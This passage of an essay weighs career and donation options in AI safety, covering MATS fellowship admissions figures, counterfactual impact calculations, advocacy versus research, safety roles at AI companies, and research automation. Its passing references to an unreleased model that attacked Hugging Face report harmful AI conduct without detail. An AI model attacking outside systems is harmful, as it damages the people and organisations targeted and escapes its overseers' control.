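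Employers can be short of operations staff and still reject most applicants. An employer may receive hundreds of applications without finding anyone who has run a finance department and understands AI safety. Someone with ten years in business may therefore have a better chance than a new graduate.

Todd has seen many people move into the field within months, though he warns that many of the jobs are very competitive. He recommends these steps:

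1. Take a short course on the main risks, the proposed solutions and the organisations involved.
2. Choose a broad type of work and some organisations that do it.
3. Ask people there how someone with your skills could help, and what would make you the strongest possible candidate in three months.
4. Apply for many jobs and fellowships.
5. Use any spare time for a small project that shows employers what you can do.

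Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, for example in a start-up or in government. Todd's example of a successful change is Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student who went to work on evidence-based policy and then AI policy. She later led the AI policy team at a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Her route took several jobs, so it supports building up experience more than switching quickly.

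### The MATS fellowship

MATS is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that trains people to work on AI safety. Applicants first describe their background and choose broad subjects, such as experiments on AI models, policy or computer security. Those who get through take tests or write about research they would like to do, and mentors then choose among the remaining candidates. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026:

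| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening, by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people on the mentors' lists went on a waiting list. Policy was even harder to get into, with 17 offers for 445 applicants (3.8%), though people could apply in more than one subject.

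Fellows work full time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks. They meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager helps them plan the project and solve problems. At the end they present their results and can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. MATS's *Autumn 2026* says that about 80% of those who applied for this extension in recent cohorts got it.

By August 2026, 631 people had taken part in MATS. MATS says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and METR. Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, took part twice. Marius Hobbhahn, whose prediction about a powerless public inspired some of the early advice to ordinary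 people, now runs Apollo Research, a safety research organisation. He says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its founders got to know each other there.

### Why the graduates' careers are weak evidence

Since MATS chooses people who are already interested in AI safety and good at research, many of them would have entered the field anyway. One accepted applicant, writing in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, was about to start a master's degree in machine learning and saw MATS as a faster way in. If, for example, 60% of fellows would have found work in the field without the programme, then out of the headline 75%, MATS would be responsible for only 15 percentage points, or about 19 people in a group of 126 rather than 95.

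In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and only 72 people replied, 46% of the alumni surveyed. In a review, MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer a later survey, so that survey's results are best treated as an upper limit.

Hobbhahn's account is more convincing because he describes how the programme brought the founders together. But it is one case, and a job or a new organisation does not necessarily reduce risk.

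A better test would compare people who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one. Small differences between applications seem to be poor predictors of who will do well, so luck probably decides many of the close cases. In three cohorts, fellows' applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings. Scores on a coding test predicted who would get in but were almost unrelated to those ratings. If 75% of those who narrowly got in later worked in AI safety, compared with 65% of those who narrowly missed, the programme's effect on such people would be about 10 percentage points.

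### What a 5% chance is worth

An applicant needs a similar comparison. The work they would do in a job isn't all their own contribution, because the employer would otherwise have hired someone else. The expected effect of applying is

p × (Y − R − A) − C

where p is the chance of getting the job, Y is what you would achieve in it and R is what your replacement would have achieved. A is the good you would have done otherwise and must give up if you take the job. C is what you could have done with the time you spent applying, and you lose that even if you fail.

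The accepted MATS applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on the whole process, including only about two on the first stage. In the following example, an applicant spends 20 hours, or 2.5 working days, for a 5% chance of a one-year job. The unit is the good someone could do in a day of calling Congress, and the other figures are invented.

- The job lasts 250 working days and each is worth five days of calls, so Y is 1,250.
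- The replacement would be 10% less effective, so R is 1,125.
- The applicant would have to give up one day of calls a month, so A is 12.
- If the application succeeds, the gain is 1,250 − 1,125 − 12 = 113.
- A 5% chance of that gain is worth 5.65, and applying costs 2.5, which leaves 3.15.

The application is worth about three days of calls. If the replacement would be only 4% less effective, the same calculation gives −0.6, and the applicant would do better to spend the 20 hours making calls. Applicants with a 5% chance of being hired need to be about 5% more effective than their replacement for the application to be worthwhile, while 2% is enough for those with a 20% chance.

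This assumes that the replacement does nothing useful after missing out on the job. If they instead take an AI safety job that would have stayed empty, and achieve 600 there, the field loses much less of their work and the expected gain rises from about 3 to 33. Replaceability is therefore a much smaller problem when organisations have money for jobs they can't fill than when many good people compete for a fixed number of places.

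Failed applications also take time. If the 2,077 people who got no offer from MATS in summer 2026 spent ten hours each, together they spent more than ten years of full-time work. An applicant can limit the time spent by doing the short first stage before deciding whether to go on. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes applying to nine groups of mentors and being rejected by eight, and recommends choosing three to five.

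A rejection is weak evidence that someone is unsuitable. That author had no machine learning experience on their CV, and two other fellowships had rejected them. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. They did better than newcomers, mostly because more of them passed the early stages. However, the most promising people may be the most likely to reapply.

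### Researchers and advocates

In a 2025 review for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Michael Dickens looked for neglected work in AI safety. The review covers 34 areas of interest and lists 77 organisations that work on AI policy and advocacy or on how AI will affect animals, the only two subjects he studied closely. Dickens made quick estimates of funding and concluded that getting safety measures adopted receives less than 10% as much as research, but he had no background in policy and only three months to write the review.

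Dickens also cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe that the United States had about three AI governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn in 2025 and found the equivalent of about 200 full-time researchers and fewer than 60 full-time advocates. He classified most people by job title, so the count may miss researchers who also brief legislators. He left out technical researchers, government employees and the ten staff of his own group, the Center for AI Policy, which Larsen had founded. The group lobbied for AI laws and was running out of money, so he had reason to want donors to favour advocates.

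Suppose that 10% more advocates would help as much as 10% more researchers. Ten percent is about six advocates or 20 researchers, so one more advocate would help more than three times as much as one more researcher. That advantage disappears if research is more than three times as important to the result, so the ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't show on its own that advocates are too scarce.

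Advocacy has grown since Green-Lowe's count, with more staff at Encode and heavy spending by Public First on the midterms. The attack on Hugging Face has also given legislators more reason to want advice. The 2025 ratio may no longer hold, but someone who is equally good at writing reports and talking to officials should probably still consider advocacy first.

### Safety jobs at the AI companies

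Some MATS graduates join the companies whose race they are worried about. Zvi warns that people who join AI companies to make AI safer usually end up making it more powerful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell. According to Todd, ten times as much computing power has recently brought the companies about ten times as much revenue, which they can spend on still more computing power. In 2025, the organization 80,000 Hours cited working at an AI company as an example of a role in which people could do "a large amount of accidental harm".

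People who take these jobs can reply that the companies will build the models anyway and that somebody has to find the dangers before release. Outsiders usually can't study an unreleased model, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. Employees can also influence a company in ways that protesters can't, as OpenAI's staff did over Brockman's planned donation to Leading the Future.

Both arguments are weaker if the company would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, because the new employee then adds little to its safety work or to the race. The employee's effect then depends on how the two would behave differently. Someone who would object to a dangerous release, or resign over it, could be worth more than a slightly better researcher who would stay quiet. But shares in the company make it expensive to leave, as Coxon's case shows.

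The particular job matters too. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, whereas testing models for deception or protecting them from theft does less to increase sales. There is no good evidence about the overall effect of the companies' safety staff on the race, because nobody can observe how it would have gone without them. Someone who can't decide could look for similar work at METR or the AI Security Institute, where it is less likely to raise an AI company's revenue.

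### If AI can do the research

AI may also soon do the work of people who train as researchers now. Todd says that once AI can do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of about 10 million researchers. One more person would then add almost nothing to the total. A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 and takes a 12-month extension will finish around April 2028, only eight months before the date in Clark's 60% estimate.

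Before that point, AI could make each researcher more valuable. If AI instantly does a share f of the work on each project and a person has to do the rest, that person can finish

1 / (1 − f)

times as many projects. That is twice as many when AI does half the work, ten times as many at 90% and a hundred times as many at 99%. At 100%, nobody needs the person at all. Todd points out that people have long predicted that AI would replace radiologists, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading scans, and the number of them employed has gone up.

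The formula is more encouraging for experienced researchers than for new ones. AI is already good at software tasks that take several hours, and beginners often learn by doing such tasks. The remaining work includes choosing which experiments matter and judging whether the results are right, which usually takes experience. People will still need to do some of this checking in safety research, because they can't simply rely on one AI system's assessment that another is safe. It therefore helps new entrants to find a mentor who will let them practise these judgements early.

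Other work may be harder to automate because people want to deal with a human. A legislator's office gives weight to constituents, and a minister may want to question an adviser face to face. This slightly favours policy and communications over research for someone starting now, though AI can already write much of the material those jobs involve.

### What $5,000 buys

People who can't change jobs can pay someone else to do the work. The winter 2027 MATS fellowship gives a rough idea of the cost. Fellows receive $6,400 a month, so $5,000 covers one fellow for a little over three weeks. Those doing technical research can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and if a fellow spends the full amount, $5,000 lasts about a week. These figures don't include housing, meals and travel, which MATS also pays for.

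Experienced staff cost more. If an engineer costs a charity $300,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, $5,000 pays for about four working days, and a hundred such gifts would pay for more than a year. Todd says METR has about 30 excellent projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter, and competes for people who could earn huge salaries at AI companies. He doesn't think METR is the best place to donate, but cites it to show that the field can still use more money.

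Todd complains that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem give their money to the Against Malaria Foundation. Those donors have a good reply, because GiveWell estimates that the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. To match that, a $5,000 gift to AI safety would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 8 billion, counting only people alive today. Many projects could plausibly do this, but any estimate of their effect would be a guess, whereas the malaria estimate rests on randomised trials.

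Large funders make it harder to tell what a gift adds. Suppose a group needs $500,000 and a foundation has decided to cover whatever other donors don't. If someone gives the group $5,000, the foundation pays $5,000 less and spends that money on something else. The donor has in effect paid for the foundation's next-best project, which may still do some good but isn't what the donor chose.

Technical research is the area where small gifts are most likely to matter less in a few years than they do now. Dickens lists several organisations that had recently invited funding applications for such work, including the AI Security Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). AI companies also pay for a lot of safety research themselves. Anthropic's planned stock market listing could add to this funding if its employees give away some of their new wealth.

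A small gift usually matters more to a new group without a large donor, or to one that large funders can't support for legal or political reasons. A volunteer group might run for months on $5,000. Political donations can also fill gaps that large funders leave, as the Bores campaign showed. Before giving, a donor can ask what the money would let the group do that it can't do now, and whether a large funder has already turned the project down. If one has, it helps to find out why, because the project may be bad.
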